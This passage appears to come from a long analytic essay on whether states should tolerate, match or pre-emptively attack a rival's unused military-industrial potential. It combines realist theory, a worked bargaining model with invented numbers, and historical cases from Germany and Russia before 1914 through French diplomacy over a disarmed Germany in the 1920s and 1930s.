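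The alliances of the early Cold War fit this view. The United States was far wealthier than the Soviet Union, especially between 1945 and 1955, yet Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan all sided with the Americans. Walt can point out that the Soviet Union was closer, had a large army in the middle of Europe and seemed more aggressive. Mearsheimer uses the same case to argue that wealth is a poor measure of military power. His explanation relies only on the Soviet army, although the United States had fielded forces too, including the world's only atomic bombs until 1949. On either explanation, the allies were not balancing against the state with the larger latent potential.

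Realists reply to Walt that state A can observe distance and offensive power without knowing what another state intends. They disagree with him about intentions, which Mearsheimer says can be "benign one day and malign the next".

Glaser's argument that a build-up is some evidence of a state's motives also applies to forces the state chooses not to build. Suppose state A thinks state B is equally likely to be greedy or to want only security. B then leaves its potential unused through a decade in which it could have profited from arming. If a greedy state had a 40 per cent chance of showing such restraint, and a security-seeker a 90 per cent chance, A should lower its estimate that B is greedy from 50 to about 31 per cent. But restraint is weak evidence of good intentions when waiting would also suit an aggressor. If a greedy B would do better by growing first and arming later, its chance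 of holding back might be 80 per cent, and A's estimate should then fall only to 47 per cent.

Even good evidence about B's present government does not refute the third premise, because that government cannot bind its successors. Bargaining theorists call this a commitment problem. Outsiders can sometimes bind future governments, as the United States did by stationing troops in West Germany and Japan, but a country with three times A's industry is unlikely to let A station troops on its soil.

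### Would waiting be too late?

The fourth premise fails if A can respond before B finishes converting, but realists can answer that response time includes politics. The realist Randall Schweller blames domestic political constraints for some failures to meet a foreign threat promptly. If A's factories need six months but its parliament would argue for a year first, A's real response time is eighteen months. This is a good reason for A to be less confident about waiting, but not necessarily a reason to build weapons. A could order machine tools, train reservists or agree in advance how an emergency budget would pass. These steps would all shorten its response time and probably alarm B less than new divisions would.

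### Possibility or probability

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that B might one day convert its potential and use it. Brooks argues that realists disagree about whether a mere possibility is enough to make a state act. Neorealists, among whom he counts Waltz and Mearsheimer, assume that states prepare for the worst case. Postclassical realists, as he calls the other branch, assume that states weigh the likelihood of an attack against the cost of preparing for it. He finds this view in Robert Gilpin's work.

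Suppose A must spend 2 units a year to offset B's potential, and would lose 100 if caught unprepared. Arming is then worthwhile if the chance of being caught is above 2 per cent a year. A state that weighs probabilities would arm at 5 per cent but not at 1 per cent, while one that prepares for the worst case would arm even at one in a million.

Brooks identifies three reasons that neorealists give for worst-case reasoning: war can destroy a state, intentions are uncertain, and only a state's own precautions can reliably protect it. He accepts that all three may be true but denies that they, or anarchy itself, force a rational state to ignore probabilities. In his view, most of the explanatory power of Waltz's theory comes from the worst-case assumption rather than from anarchy. He compares this assumption to minimax, a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But minimax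 favours arming only if arming cannot itself lead to disaster, and A's weapons could cause a war by frightening B.

A realist could defend early balancing while still reasoning from probabilities. If A would lose 10,000 units in a defeat rather than 100, arming is worthwhile at an annual risk of only 0.02 per cent. Snyder similarly argues that Waltz and Mearsheimer draw such different conclusions from nearly the same assumptions because Mearsheimer assumes, without saying so, that states value security far more highly than Waltz's states do. On this reading, the disagreement is partly about how much a state would give up to be a little safer, which anarchy alone does not determine.

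Brooks also finds that neorealists expect states to discount the future heavily, putting military readiness now ahead of economic strength later. A state that does this has little reason to fear latent potential. If A counts each year's losses at four-fifths of the previous year's, a loss of 100 that B could inflict in ten years weighs only about 11 today. Such a government should worry about the divisions on its border and hardly at all about a steel industry that might equip more divisions in a decade. Copeland's argument about declining states requires them to look much further ahead.

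### Three tests from the 1990s

Brooks compared the two branches with what states did after the Cold War. Christopher Layne, a neorealist, had argued that a hegemon's "actual or latent military capabilities will result in balancing regardless of its intentions", and expected Germany and Japan to become military great powers to offset the United States. But German defence spending had fallen every year since 1990, and the Japanese cabinet had approved significant military cuts in November 1995. Both countries had also reaffirmed their alliances with Washington.

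Layne had said that balancing against the United States might take time, perhaps as much as fifty years. Brooks replies that neorealists cannot keep extending the deadline without saying what signs of balancing they expect to see along the way. Germany and Japan have since rearmed considerably, but they did so as American allies, Germany in response to Russia and Japan mainly in response to China and North Korea. Their failure to balance against the United States, which had vast fielded forces as well as latent potential, is hard to reconcile with the view that latent potential alone would provoke balancing.

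Ukraine inherited nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union, and in 1993 Mearsheimer predicted that it would keep them because of the danger from Russia. Keeping them would have been expensive and would have meant losing Western aid and trade. The United States pledged over $900 million in direct assistance, Russia offered to forgive energy debts, and the last of some 1,900 warheads left for Russia in June 1996. Brooks counts Ukraine's disarmament as a marked anomaly for neorealism. Russia then seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a far larger invasion in 2022, so a realist can say that Ukraine bet that an attack was unlikely and lost. The invasions are relevant to whether Ukraine chose wisely, if it could have afforded and controlled the weapons at all, but the prediction that states will refuse such gambles was still wrong in this case.

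Brooks's third test concerned trade among developing countries. Neorealists expect rivals to avoid cooperation that might strengthen the other side more. Yet Brazil and Argentina both joined the trade bloc Mercosur despite a long military rivalry, and members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations agreed on a free trade area while disputing the Spratly Islands.

Waltz suggested that nuclear weapons had made security easier to achieve and so let states concentrate on their economies. Brooks replied that Germany and Japan had no nuclear weapons, that Ukraine was giving up its own, and that none of the developing countries in the trade blocs had them. His reply is less convincing for Germany and Japan, which were under American nuclear protection.

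### Reasons to leave a rival's potential alone

A state that takes the danger seriously may still decide against balancing, most obviously because of the cost. If arming cut A's annual growth from 3 to 2 per cent, its economy would be about 18 per cent smaller after twenty years than it would otherwise have been, and B's advantage in potential would be larger. Gilpin and the historian Paul Kennedy argue that a declining power may sensibly give up some commitments to rebuild its economic strength. Neorealists reply that a state has to survive the next few years to enjoy the growth, which is a much stronger argument when B already has an army nearby than when it has only the factories to equip one.

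A may also hope that other states will balance against B, which scholars call buck-passing. If C and D also border B, A gains from their armies whether or not it helps to pay for them. Buck-passing is especially tempting when B's capacity is unused, because no emergency forces a decision. But C and D can reason the same way. Waltz, in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), observes that many people have blamed the Second World War on some states' failure to combine in time. Mearsheimer expects buck-passing to give way to a balancing coalition as a potential hegemon grows stronger, and Snyder has argued that states eventually expect to lose less by resisting than by letting the aggression succeed. Neither mechanism guarantees that the coalition will form before B finishes converting its capacity.

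Trade gives A a further reason to leave B alone, because B's civilian industry sells to A and buys from it. Neorealists object that trade may enrich B more than A. If A gains 1 unit from a year's trade and B gains 3, A is richer but has lost ground to B. This objection depends on B losing its 3 units if A stopped trading. If C would take A's place, A would give up its own gain without slowing B much.

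Finally, arming may bring about the conversion that A fears, as in the spiral model. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that B converts and attacks an unprepared A, causing 100 units of damage. A's expected loss is 1 unit a year. Now suppose A spends 2 units on arms that would reduce the damage to 40, but that frighten B enough to raise the chance of war to 5 per cent. A's expected loss rises to 4 units, with 2 spent on arms and 2 expected from war damage. Snyder points out that discussions of the security dilemma often leave out the opposite risk, that a rival will exploit inaction and do far greater harm. If B intended to attack anyway and A's arms would deter it, the same 2 units would be worth spending.

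### The security curve

The balancing argument has consequences for B as well as for A. Waltz wrote that a state with too little strength may invite attack, while one with too much may lead others to arm and ally against it. In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics* (2011), Davide Fiammenghi develops this idea into a curve relating a state's share of power to its chance of survival.

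When a state is weak, gaining power makes it safer because it deters enemies and attracts allies. Beyond a certain point, its allies need its protection less and fear its control more. Some leave, neutral states begin to take sides, and its rivals gain confidence, so each further increase in power makes it less secure. Fiammenghi's examples include Germany, which was stronger in 1905 than it had been under Bismarck in 1887 but less secure. If the state keeps growing, it may become too strong for any coalition to defeat. Other states then stop resisting and align with it, which scholars call bandwagoning, and its security rises again.

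Fiammenghi puts the first turning point at roughly one third of the military resources in the system, based on a study of European balancing by Jack Levy and William Thompson. The second should in principle come at half, when the state matches everyone else combined, but he lowers it to about 45 per cent because coalitions are hard to organise. He treats both figures as approximations. The first applies to Europe's continental powers, as Levy and Thompson found that balancing against leading naval powers was much rarer and depended more on what those powers did.

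The curve offers a way to reconcile the realists, since Mearsheimer's advice to gain power suits a state on the first slope and Waltz's caution suits one near the top. Fiammenghi also uses it to explain why other states did not balance against the United States after the Cold War, since he places the country beyond the second turning point. Mearsheimer would presumably answer that no government can know when it has reached the top. A more general difficulty is that an absence of balancing is consistent with the curve both below a third and above 45 per cent, so only the range in between allows a clear test.

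Both thresholds refer to military capabilities, so a state can be well below the first even if converting its potential would carry it past the second. Suppose B has 25 of the 100 units of force in its region and its neighbours add none. B reaches one third of the new total when it has 37.5 units, and 45 per cent when it has a little over 61. If it needs ten years to add those 36 units, its neighbours have most of that time to combine against it. If it needs one year, it could pass from the first threshold to the second before they had agreed on terms. Fiammenghi allows for this when he writes that balancing fails if a would-be hegemon rises too fast for effective opposition. Neighbours of a state that can convert quickly therefore have reason to agree in advance what each would contribute if conversion began, which would cost them much less than arming against its unused capacity.

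## When to tolerate, match or attack: a worked bargaining model

Before it arms, finds allies or attacks, A might try to negotiate. B's factories do A no harm while they stay civilian, and both states would lose lives and money in a war. Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because of such losses, both states would, under very broad conditions, prefer some peaceful settlement to war. The puzzle is why states sometimes fail to reach or trust such a settlement.

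### The commitment problem

One of Fearon's answers is that the settlement may not last. Suppose B offers A generous terms today and converts its industry next year. B can then demand better terms, and no authority can hold it to the old ones. A can foresee this, so it may prefer to fight while it is still likely to win.

This commitment problem can arise even if B's government stays the same and its motives are not in doubt. In Fearon's model each state knows exactly what the other wants, and both would like to avoid the costs of war. The declining state attacks because it "fears the peace" it would have to accept, not because it expects to be attacked later. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait in 1991. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but by controlling more of the world's oil it could have gained a great deal of leverage over an oil-dependent economy.

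A's inability to make binding promises also contributes to the problem. If A could commit to fighting next year rather than making concessions, B would gain nothing from its new strength and A would have no reason to attack now. B could also make itself safer by giving away some of the sources of its strength, which is easier with provinces than with an industrial workforce. Fearon thinks the old European practice of compensating rivals for one state's territorial gains may have worked this way.

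Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a general condition for such wars. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the disputed prize after each state gets what it could win by fighting. If war destroys a fifth of the prize and both states are very patient, the declining state attacks when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. The same threshold applies to surprise attack, because a state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first, so talking can itself shift power.

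### Three options and their value

An example with invented numbers shows how A might choose between waiting, arming and attacking. It follows the structure of Fearon's model but makes B's conversion uncertain.

A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every period, which might be a year. Each values a benefit next period at 0.95 of the same benefit now (the discount factor), so the whole prize for ever is worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² and so on, or 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. A would win a war today with probability 0.7. War would cost A 2, once, and the winner would keep the entire prize for good. Attacking now is therefore worth

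0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12.

If A waits, the most B can give it this period is the whole prize, worth 1. Before the next period B converts with probability q. A's chance of winning would then fall to 0.4, and war would be worth only 0.4 × 20 − 2 = 6. If B does not convert, war is still worth 12. The example assumes that B makes the offers in later periods and gives A just enough to keep it from fighting, so A's future is worth either 6 or 12. No further shifts in power follow. Peace is then worth at most

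1 + 0.95 × [12(1 − q) + 6q] = 12.4 − 5.7q.

Attacking beats waiting when 5.7q exceeds 0.4, which means that war is the better choice once the chance that B will convert, q, is above about 7 per cent. The threshold is this low because conversion would leave A much worse off permanently, while peace is only 0.4 better than war even when B is certain not to convert.

B would rather make concessions than be attacked. To keep A at peace it has to hand over 0.6 + 5.7q of this period's prize, which is 0.6 if conversion is impossible and nearly 0.89 if its probability is 5 per cent. At 7 per cent B has to give up the whole prize, and above that it cannot offer enough to prevent an attack. After a successful conversion it need give A only 0.3 a period. In this example, then, the feared state has to make larger concessions early on, before its unused capacity brings it any benefit.

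Suppose A can spend 0.3 on arms this period, and that this would completely cancel the effect of a conversion. Arming early is then worth 12.4 − 0.3 = 12.1. This is always better than attacking, and it is better than waiting when 5.7q exceeds 0.3, that is, when q is above about 0.053.

| Chance that B converts (q) | Waiting | Arming early | Attacking | Best choice | Best choice if A cannot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
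| 2 per cent | 12.29 | 12.10 | 12.00 | Wait | Wait |
| 5 per cent | 12.12 | 12.10 | 12.00 | Wait | Wait |
| 6 per cent | 12.06 | 12.10 | 12.00 | Arm | Wait |
| 10 per cent | 11.83 | 12.10 | 12.00 | Arm | Attack |

A's choice depends on the cost of arming as well as the danger. If arming cost more than 0.4, A would never arm. It would wait at low values of q and attack at high ones.

### What the assumptions do

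So far the example has assumed that A cannot react once B starts converting. If A can detect a conversion and still arm in time at the same cost, it pays 0.3 only if B converts. Waiting is then worth 12.4 − 0.3q, which is better than arming early unless B is certain to convert. An emergency programme would probably cost more. Even if it cost 1.5, five times as much, A should still wait as long as q is below 20 per cent.

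More reliable warning greatly raises the value of q at which A should stop waiting. That value is 10 per cent if A has an even chance of timely warning, and about 36 per cent if the chance is 90 per cent. A might therefore gain more from better intelligence than from another division.

The threshold for attack depends heavily on which state makes the offers in later bargaining. Fearon lets the rising state make them, as the example does, while Powell lets the declining state do so. Suppose A makes the offers and war would also reduce B's payoff by 2. B would accept a future worth 4 if it had not converted and 10 if it had, leaving A with 16 or 10. Peace is then worth up to 16.2 − 5.7q to A, and attack becomes the better choice only when q is above about 0.74. The 7 per cent figure should therefore not be taken as a forecast of how states behave. The comparison between waiting and arming depends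 less on who makes the offers. B's conversion still lowers A's payoff by 6, so if this period's division is the same whether or not A arms, the threshold for arming stays at about 5 per cent.

If A discounted the future more heavily, with a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.95, the whole prize would be worth only 5, and A should attack only if q were above 58 per cent.

Raising the cost of war has little effect at first. If war cost A 6 rather than 2, the threshold for attack would rise only from 7 to about 11 per cent, because a costlier war also weakens A's position in all later bargaining. If war cost more than 14, A would never attack, because attacking would be worth less than giving up the entire prize. A cost of 13 is enough to prevent an attack if B hands over everything for one period. Nuclear retaliation could easily push the cost past that point.

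The example also assumes that a war would settle the dispute permanently. If B could rebuild its factories after losing, victory would only postpone the dispute and would be worth less than 20 to A.

The speed of conversion may be the most important assumption for unused capacity. Suppose B is certain to convert, but so slowly that A's chance of winning falls by 2 percentage points a period. After fifteen periods it has dropped from 0.7 to 0.4, the same decline as before. A loses 0.38 from each step, just under the 0.4 that B can make up by conceding more now, so A never gains by attacking. Powell describes a similar result that Fearon obtained for territory that itself adds to military strength. If each concession shifts power only slightly, the states move through a series of concessions without fighting. Slow growth can leave A just as weak as a sudden conversion would, but it gives B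 time to make the concessions that keep A from attacking.

### When arming makes conversion more likely

So far, A's arms could not affect q. Suppose instead that arming might alarm B and raise q, and that A's arms would cancel only nine-tenths of the damage from a conversion. If q stays at 6 per cent, A's expected loss is 0.34 from waiting and 0.33 from arming, including the 0.3 spent on arms, so arming is very slightly better. But if arming raises q to 20 per cent, the expected loss from arming rises to 0.41, which is worse than waiting and slightly worse than the 0.4 loss from attacking at once. A should therefore wait if it expects this reaction.

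B gains only a tenth as much by converting against an armed A as against an unarmed one, so if the two states understood each other's aims, A's arms should make B less likely to convert. They make B more likely to convert only if B misreads them, as in the spiral model. Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, analyses the spiral with game theory and finds that fear of provoking a peaceful rival can also keep a state from arming.

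An arms race can also lead to war by making peace too expensive. Suppose a fixed division gives A 0.7 of the prize each period, worth 14 in total, while war is worth 12. If A has to spend more than 0.1 every period to protect its share, it does better to fight once and stop paying. At 0.3 every period, peace is worth only 8. Powell treats this as a separate route to war because it requires no shift in power. He quotes a letter that President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower apparently believed that the United States could deter a Soviet attack, but worried that paying for this indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. The United States kept paying and did not attack.

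### Conversion that is hard to see

In the example, B converts by chance. But Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in military strength, whereas many scholars had treated them as a by-product of economic growth. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, goes further, saying that shifts fast enough to create a serious danger of war almost always come from such decisions. If that is right, the commitment problem gives A much more reason to fear B's conversion than B's growth.

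It also means B has to consider how A will respond. Suppose A cannot arm in time but can still attack if it catches B converting. With war costing B 2, B can expect 8 if it leaves its capacity unused and 4 if A attacks. If A always notices, the threat of attack keeps B from converting, so A never has to carry it out. Debs and Monteiro show that peace prevails when such investments are perfectly transparent.

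Secrecy changes this, because an undetected conversion would raise B's total from 8 to 13.7. B would be tempted to try it unless it thought the chance of being caught was above about 59 per cent. A knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that B is converting its capacity, and B may in fact have left that capacity alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) observes that a similar fear could tempt rivals to attack American AI projects.

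*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models bargaining over time. One state can invest in a nuclear weapons programme, and the other gets imperfect information about its progress. Unless they make a deal, the observer watches and attacks only when success seems imminent. The outcome then depends heavily on luck, because the programme may succeed before the observer realises how close it is, or the observer may fight a war over progress that never happened. In the model, no war occurs once the programme has produced a weapon, because the observer offers terms that the new nuclear state will accept. The risk of war is therefore concentrated in the period just before the weapon is complete.

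They also conclude that better monitoring, or measures to slow a programme down, may encourage states to pursue the bomb. One likely reason is that an observer who trusts its information can wait longer before acting, which makes starting a programme safer. This is consistent with the earlier result about warning, which held B's behaviour fixed and covered only what A should do.

In later work on nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe find that agreement is most likely either early, while a programme is rudimentary, or late, when the observer thinks it is close to success. A late deal is backed by the threat of immediate attack, but it must also offer the state more. A state that expects a generous late offer has reason to refuse an early one and keep working. Waiting can therefore increase what A must offer B to stop.

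States have options between waiting and full-scale arming or attack. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that is unsure of its rival's aims and adopts limited containment short of war. In the model, containment reduces what a hostile rival can gain by pretending to be friendly, so cooperative behaviour becomes better evidence of good intentions. This evidence is good enough to keep the declining state from attacking even during a large shift in power. However, containment also causes some competition between states whose aims are compatible.

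### Why states do not simply show each other everything

Even if visible conversion keeps the peace, a state that reveals its capabilities may lose the advantage they would give it in a war, as Fearon noted in 1995. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Convincing the Russians of its strength might have won it the concessions it wanted. But Russia had no reason to believe claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

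States can partly limit their arms without complete openness. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), Fearon models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Each can hold down the other's spending by threatening to return to costly competition. But neither can safely cut its forces so far that the other could gain by suddenly building up and attacking. By this logic, states that can quickly turn unused capacity into arms need larger standing forces even when they cooperate.

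A treaty with inspections might allow deeper cuts. But Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring is itself the main obstacle, because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also help a rival to attack. They find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the US-Soviet rivalry during the Cold War.

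The worked example shows how the trade-off can rule out a treaty. Suppose inspections would prove that B was not converting, and so remove A's reason to attack, but would also reveal enough about B's defences to raise A's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.75. War would then be worth 13 to A rather than 12, so B would have to concede more in every later period, and B's total would fall from 8 to 7. B should accept inspectors only if it thinks the chance that A will otherwise attack is above 25 per cent. If inspections instead raised A's chance of winning to 0.9, B's total would fall to 4, the same as it expects if A attacks today. B would then gain nothing by admitting inspectors, even if it had nothing to hide and was certain that A would attack without them.

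## How great powers reacted to rivals' potential, 1906 to 1941

State A in the bargaining model knew how likely B was to convert, but real governments have to guess. Germany before 1914, Britain after 1916, France in the 1920s and Japan in 1941 each faced a rival that could greatly outgrow or outbuild it, and each left a good record of what its leaders thought about that potential. Historians study these episodes because they had consequences, so the cases cannot show how often unused capacity frightens governments. They are more useful for showing what leaders were looking at when they decided to act.

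### Germany and Russia, 1906 to 1914

In 1906 Russia had just lost a war to Japan and barely survived a revolution. It already had more than twice Germany's population and far more land, but Germany's leaders did not see this as an emergency. Over the next five years they spent heavily on battleships to compete with Britain and let the army grow slowly. Germany trained only about half of its young men as soldiers, while France trained about four-fifths, so Germany had a large unused reserve of its own. *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, stresses that the chancellor controlled the pace of German armament, guided by domestic and financial considerations.

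Russia was also far behind Germany in industry, making about a quarter as much steel in 1913. But before the war it began to put more of its people and growing revenue to military use. After a crisis over Morocco in 1911 and the Balkan wars that began in 1912, Germany passed two army laws, the second of which added more than 130,000 men. France lengthened military service from two years to three. Russia adopted its Great Programme, which would add about 470,000 men to its peacetime army by 1917, an increase of some 40 per cent. Each government drew on manpower that it had previously left in civilian life, and each gave the others' actions as the reason.

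Russia's new railways worried German planners at least as much as the extra men. The German war plan sent most of the army against France first, assuming Russia would need about six weeks to attack in strength. French loans were paying for lines towards the German frontier, and by the usual estimate Russia would have been able to assemble most of its army there in about 18 days by 1917, compared with about 30 before. That change would have made the German plan unworkable. As with Nicholson's line to Seistan, the worry was how soon an army could arrive.

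In 1914, German leaders voiced fears about Russia's future strength. On 18 July, the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years. By then, he wrote, it would have built its Baltic fleet and strategic railways, and would crush Germany with the number of its soldiers. Earlier that month, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg said that the future belonged to Russia, which "grows and grows", according to the diary of his aide Kurt Riezler. Historians have disputed whether Riezler rewrote his July 1914 entries afterward. Jagow later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, had urged him that spring to bring about a war before Russia finished arming.

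On Copeland's reading, Bethmann Hollweg wanted a major war in 1914, while Germany could still win it. This timing fits the historian Lambi's account in *Epilogue Conclusions*, in which the army saw the crisis as the opportunity for the preventive war it had advocated since 1912. German officers thought that the Russian army lacked confidence, that the change to three-year service had temporarily weakened the French, and that German artillery was better than that of either country, especially in howitzers. These judgements concerned the forces that existed that summer, and they made Germany's current position look unusually good as well as making its future look bad.

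The generals' advice is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had given it so often. The elder Moltke, uncle of the chief of staff in 1914, asked Bismarck for a preventive war in 1875 and again in 1887, and 1914-1918-online also lists a demand by Alfred von Schlieffen in 1905, when Russia was very weak. Soldiers who recommend war both when a rival is rising and when it is weak are not responding only to its rise. The civilian leaders' willingness to run the risk was new in 1914.

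Copeland's critics explain that willingness differently. Many historians think Bethmann Hollweg hoped that Austria-Hungary could defeat Serbia without a general war, and accepted the danger of one because Germany needed to keep its only reliable ally among the great powers. Others, following the historian Fritz Fischer, think German leaders wanted to dominate the continent and were using Russia's growth as an excuse. Jagow's letter can support more than one of these explanations, because he also wrote that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany must not shirk the fight if it came.

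Fear of Russia explains Germany's risk-taking better than it explains the crisis, which began with an assassination in Sarajevo and Austria's decision to punish Serbia for it. If neither had happened, Russia might well have completed the Great Programme in peace. In July 1914 Jagow listed soldiers, ships and railways that Russia had already begun to pay for, which suggests that Germany feared Russia's armament more than its unused capacity. Bethmann Hollweg's remark about Russia growing sounds like fear of capacity itself, but Russia's population had been growing for decades without leading Germany to war.

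### Britain and the United States, 1916 to 1922

By 1913 the American economy was more than twice the size of Britain's, but the Royal Navy was building ships to counter Germany's. American wealth became an urgent naval problem for Britain only after August 1916, when Congress authorised ten battleships, six battlecruisers and about 140 smaller vessels, to be started within three years. According to Navy General Board, a naval history website, the programme was aimed mainly at Japan but implicitly challenged British superiority. The United States then postponed most of the big ships to build destroyers and merchant ships for the war. When the war ended, Britain still had the largest navy.

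The Americans soon found that they could use unbuilt ships in negotiations. At the Paris peace conference in early 1919, the British wanted them to give up their building plans, which by then included a proposal for a second programme as large as the 1916 one. In April the Americans agreed to drop the second programme but kept the 1916 ships on order, and the British agreed to support the American position on the covenant of the League of Nations.

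By 1921 Britain was badly placed to compete in a naval race. It owed the United States more than $4 billion, and its economy was in a severe slump. The inconclusive battle of Jutland and the success of submarines had made politicians doubt whether battleships were worth their cost, and the Dominions would not help to pay for new ones. Japan had its own plan for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. According to the account of the naval treaty in 1914-1918-online, a continued race would have been the worst outcome for Britain, which could have come only third. That ranking is more plausible for new ships than for shipyards, since British yards were still among the best in the world. Britain could still respond, and it ordered four very large battlecruisers in October 1921, but it was unclear how long it could pay for a race.

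The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington Conference on 12 November by naming the ships each country should scrap. The United States would give up 30 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), half of them still under construction, totalling 845,740 tons. Britain would give up 583,375 tons, including the four new battlecruisers, and Japan 448,928. "Preparation for offensive naval war will stop now", he said. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, called the proposals "bold and statesmanlike", according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

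The treaty that followed in February 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, and stopped most new construction for ten years. Japan's delegates had argued at first that the existing British, American and Japanese fleets had a ratio of 147 to 100 to 70.5. By that count, Britain gave up a 47 percent lead over the American fleet without a fight, and a naval supremacy that had lasted more than a century.

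Britain's concession is probably the best historical example of Knorr's point that power can work silently. But the American shipyards had existed for years before Britain conceded anything, and Hughes was bargaining with fifteen half-built ships. Offering to give them up was a valuable concession because the United States could plausibly have finished them. If Congress had never voted for them, Hughes could only have made a general threat to build, which Britain would have had less reason to believe.

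Britain might have conceded to a partly empty threat. The U.S. Navy's own history describes popular rejection of high defence spending at the time, and Congress later refused to build the fleet even to the treaty's limits. Congress probably would not have paid for the whole 1916 programme. British ministers could not be sure of that, and they had little to gain by finding out, because their own voters wanted lower spending too.

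Britain could also accept parity because it trusted the United States, and no British government seriously expected to fight it. An American fleet of equal size was therefore more a loss of status than a danger. In return for the concession, Britain got a treaty that kept Japan's fleet well below its own, which a race might not have done. The treaty also set no limit on the total tonnage of cruisers, which Britain particularly needed to protect its trade routes. Britain and the United States quarrelled over cruisers for the rest of the decade.

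### France and a disarmed Germany, 1919 to 1936

Germany after the Treaty of Versailles is modern history's closest example of a great power with military potential but almost no forces. The treaty limited its army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. But Germany still had more than 60 million people, compared with about 40 million in France, and the chemical, steel and engineering industries that had supplied its army for four years. French governments saw that the existing military balance was artificial and tried to have this recognised in international law.

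Their chance came when the League of Nations began to prepare a general disarmament conference. In December 1925 the League's Council sent a Preparatory Commission a list of questions, starting with what "armaments" meant. The commission was to consider how population, resources and railways should affect the forces each state could keep. It was also to consider conversion time, which the Council described as "the time required, varying with different States, to transform peace armaments into war armaments".

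The French argued that a limit on armies alone would favour countries with large populations and much industry. If France and Germany each kept 200,000 soldiers, they would be equal on the day a war began and very unequal a year later. The French therefore concluded that the League had to count war potential when it decided how many soldiers each state could have. The British held that a treaty could limit only the forces that states kept in peacetime. A September 1926 newspaper report in the Papers Past archive describes this as a sharp difference over the whole problem of disarmament, which arose as soon as the commission tried to define its subject.

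The attempt to define armaments soon drew mockery. Time magazine reported in 1926 that French members of the commission's military committee had claimed birth rates and agricultural machinery as armaments. The Dutch suggested that fog and pigs might qualify in some circumstances, the Swedes added favourable ocean currents, and the Germans named Marshal Foch. Definition was difficult because almost everything in a country helps it to fight a long war, and nobody had a way to compare the military value of coal with that of infantry.

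The New Zealand Herald's *Disarmament Report* (1926), a short cable from Paris in October, said that the commission was reported to have endorsed the French view that manpower and industrial resources must be taken into account, and that Britain and the United States contested it. Both countries had large industries and small peacetime armies, so a formula that included industry would have put them at a disadvantage. France was no more consistent, since it resisted any limit on its many trained reservists, a form of potential much closer to use than a steelworks. The commission's 1930 draft treaty limited neither industry nor trained reserves, and Germany refused to accept it, partly because it left out the reserves.

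Civil aircraft caused a narrower and more practical dispute. The League's list of questions included whether any device could distinguish civil from military aircraft and, if not, how to work out what civil aircraft added to a country's air strength. The Allies had already tried one method on Germany, under 1922 rules that treated an aircraft as military if it could fly faster than 170 kilometres an hour, climb above 4,000 metres or carry a load of more than 600 kilograms. But a good airliner needs speed and carrying capacity as much as a bomber does, so the rules also stopped German companies from building them. The Allies dropped most of the rules in 1926.

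When the disarmament conference finally met in February 1932, the French war minister, André Tardieu, proposed putting civil aviation under international control and giving the League a police force. Taking both civil and military aircraft out of national hands would have removed the need to tell them apart, but few other governments wanted an international airline industry. A British draft of March 1933 would have limited each major power to 500 military aircraft and made their complete abolition depend on finding a way to supervise civil flying, which nobody had done. Germany left the conference that October.

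The Junkers Ju 52 later showed that France was right to think airliners could quickly be turned into bombers. It entered airline service in 1932, and from 1934 the new German air force used a modified version as its main bomber until it had better ones. In the Spanish Civil War, Ju 52s bombed Madrid and, in April 1937, Guernica, but they were slow and vulnerable, and purpose-built bombers were already replacing them. The conversions gave Germany a weak bomber force for two or three years, and it probably gained more from the factories and pilots that civil aviation had sustained than from the airliners.

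Outside international conferences, France reacted to German potential mainly by looking for allies and building fortifications. It signed treaties with Poland in 1921 and Czechoslovakia in 1924, and in 1930 its parliament voted nearly 3 billion francs for the Maginot Line. In 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, the centre of German coal and steel production, though the official reason was unpaid reparations. But France also cut military service to 18 months in 1923 and to one year in 1928. If German capacity alone had been enough to alarm France, it should not have shrunk its army while Germany had one and a half times its population.

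France began to arm after Germany did. In March 1935, when Germany announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, France returned to two-year military service. Its first large rearmament programme, worth 14 billion francs, came in September 1936, six months after German troops had entered the demilitarised Rhineland. By then Germany had been rearming for more than three years.

Money, pacifism and a shortage of young men after wartime losses explain much of the delay. So does the treaty, since France could hope until the mid-1930s that its limits would hold. French speeches about war potential also helped France bargain, because counting Germany's industry would have justified a larger French army. The fortifications are better evidence that the fear was real, since France was unlikely to spend 3 billion francs just to strengthen its bargaining position.

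### Japan and the United States, 1940 to 1941

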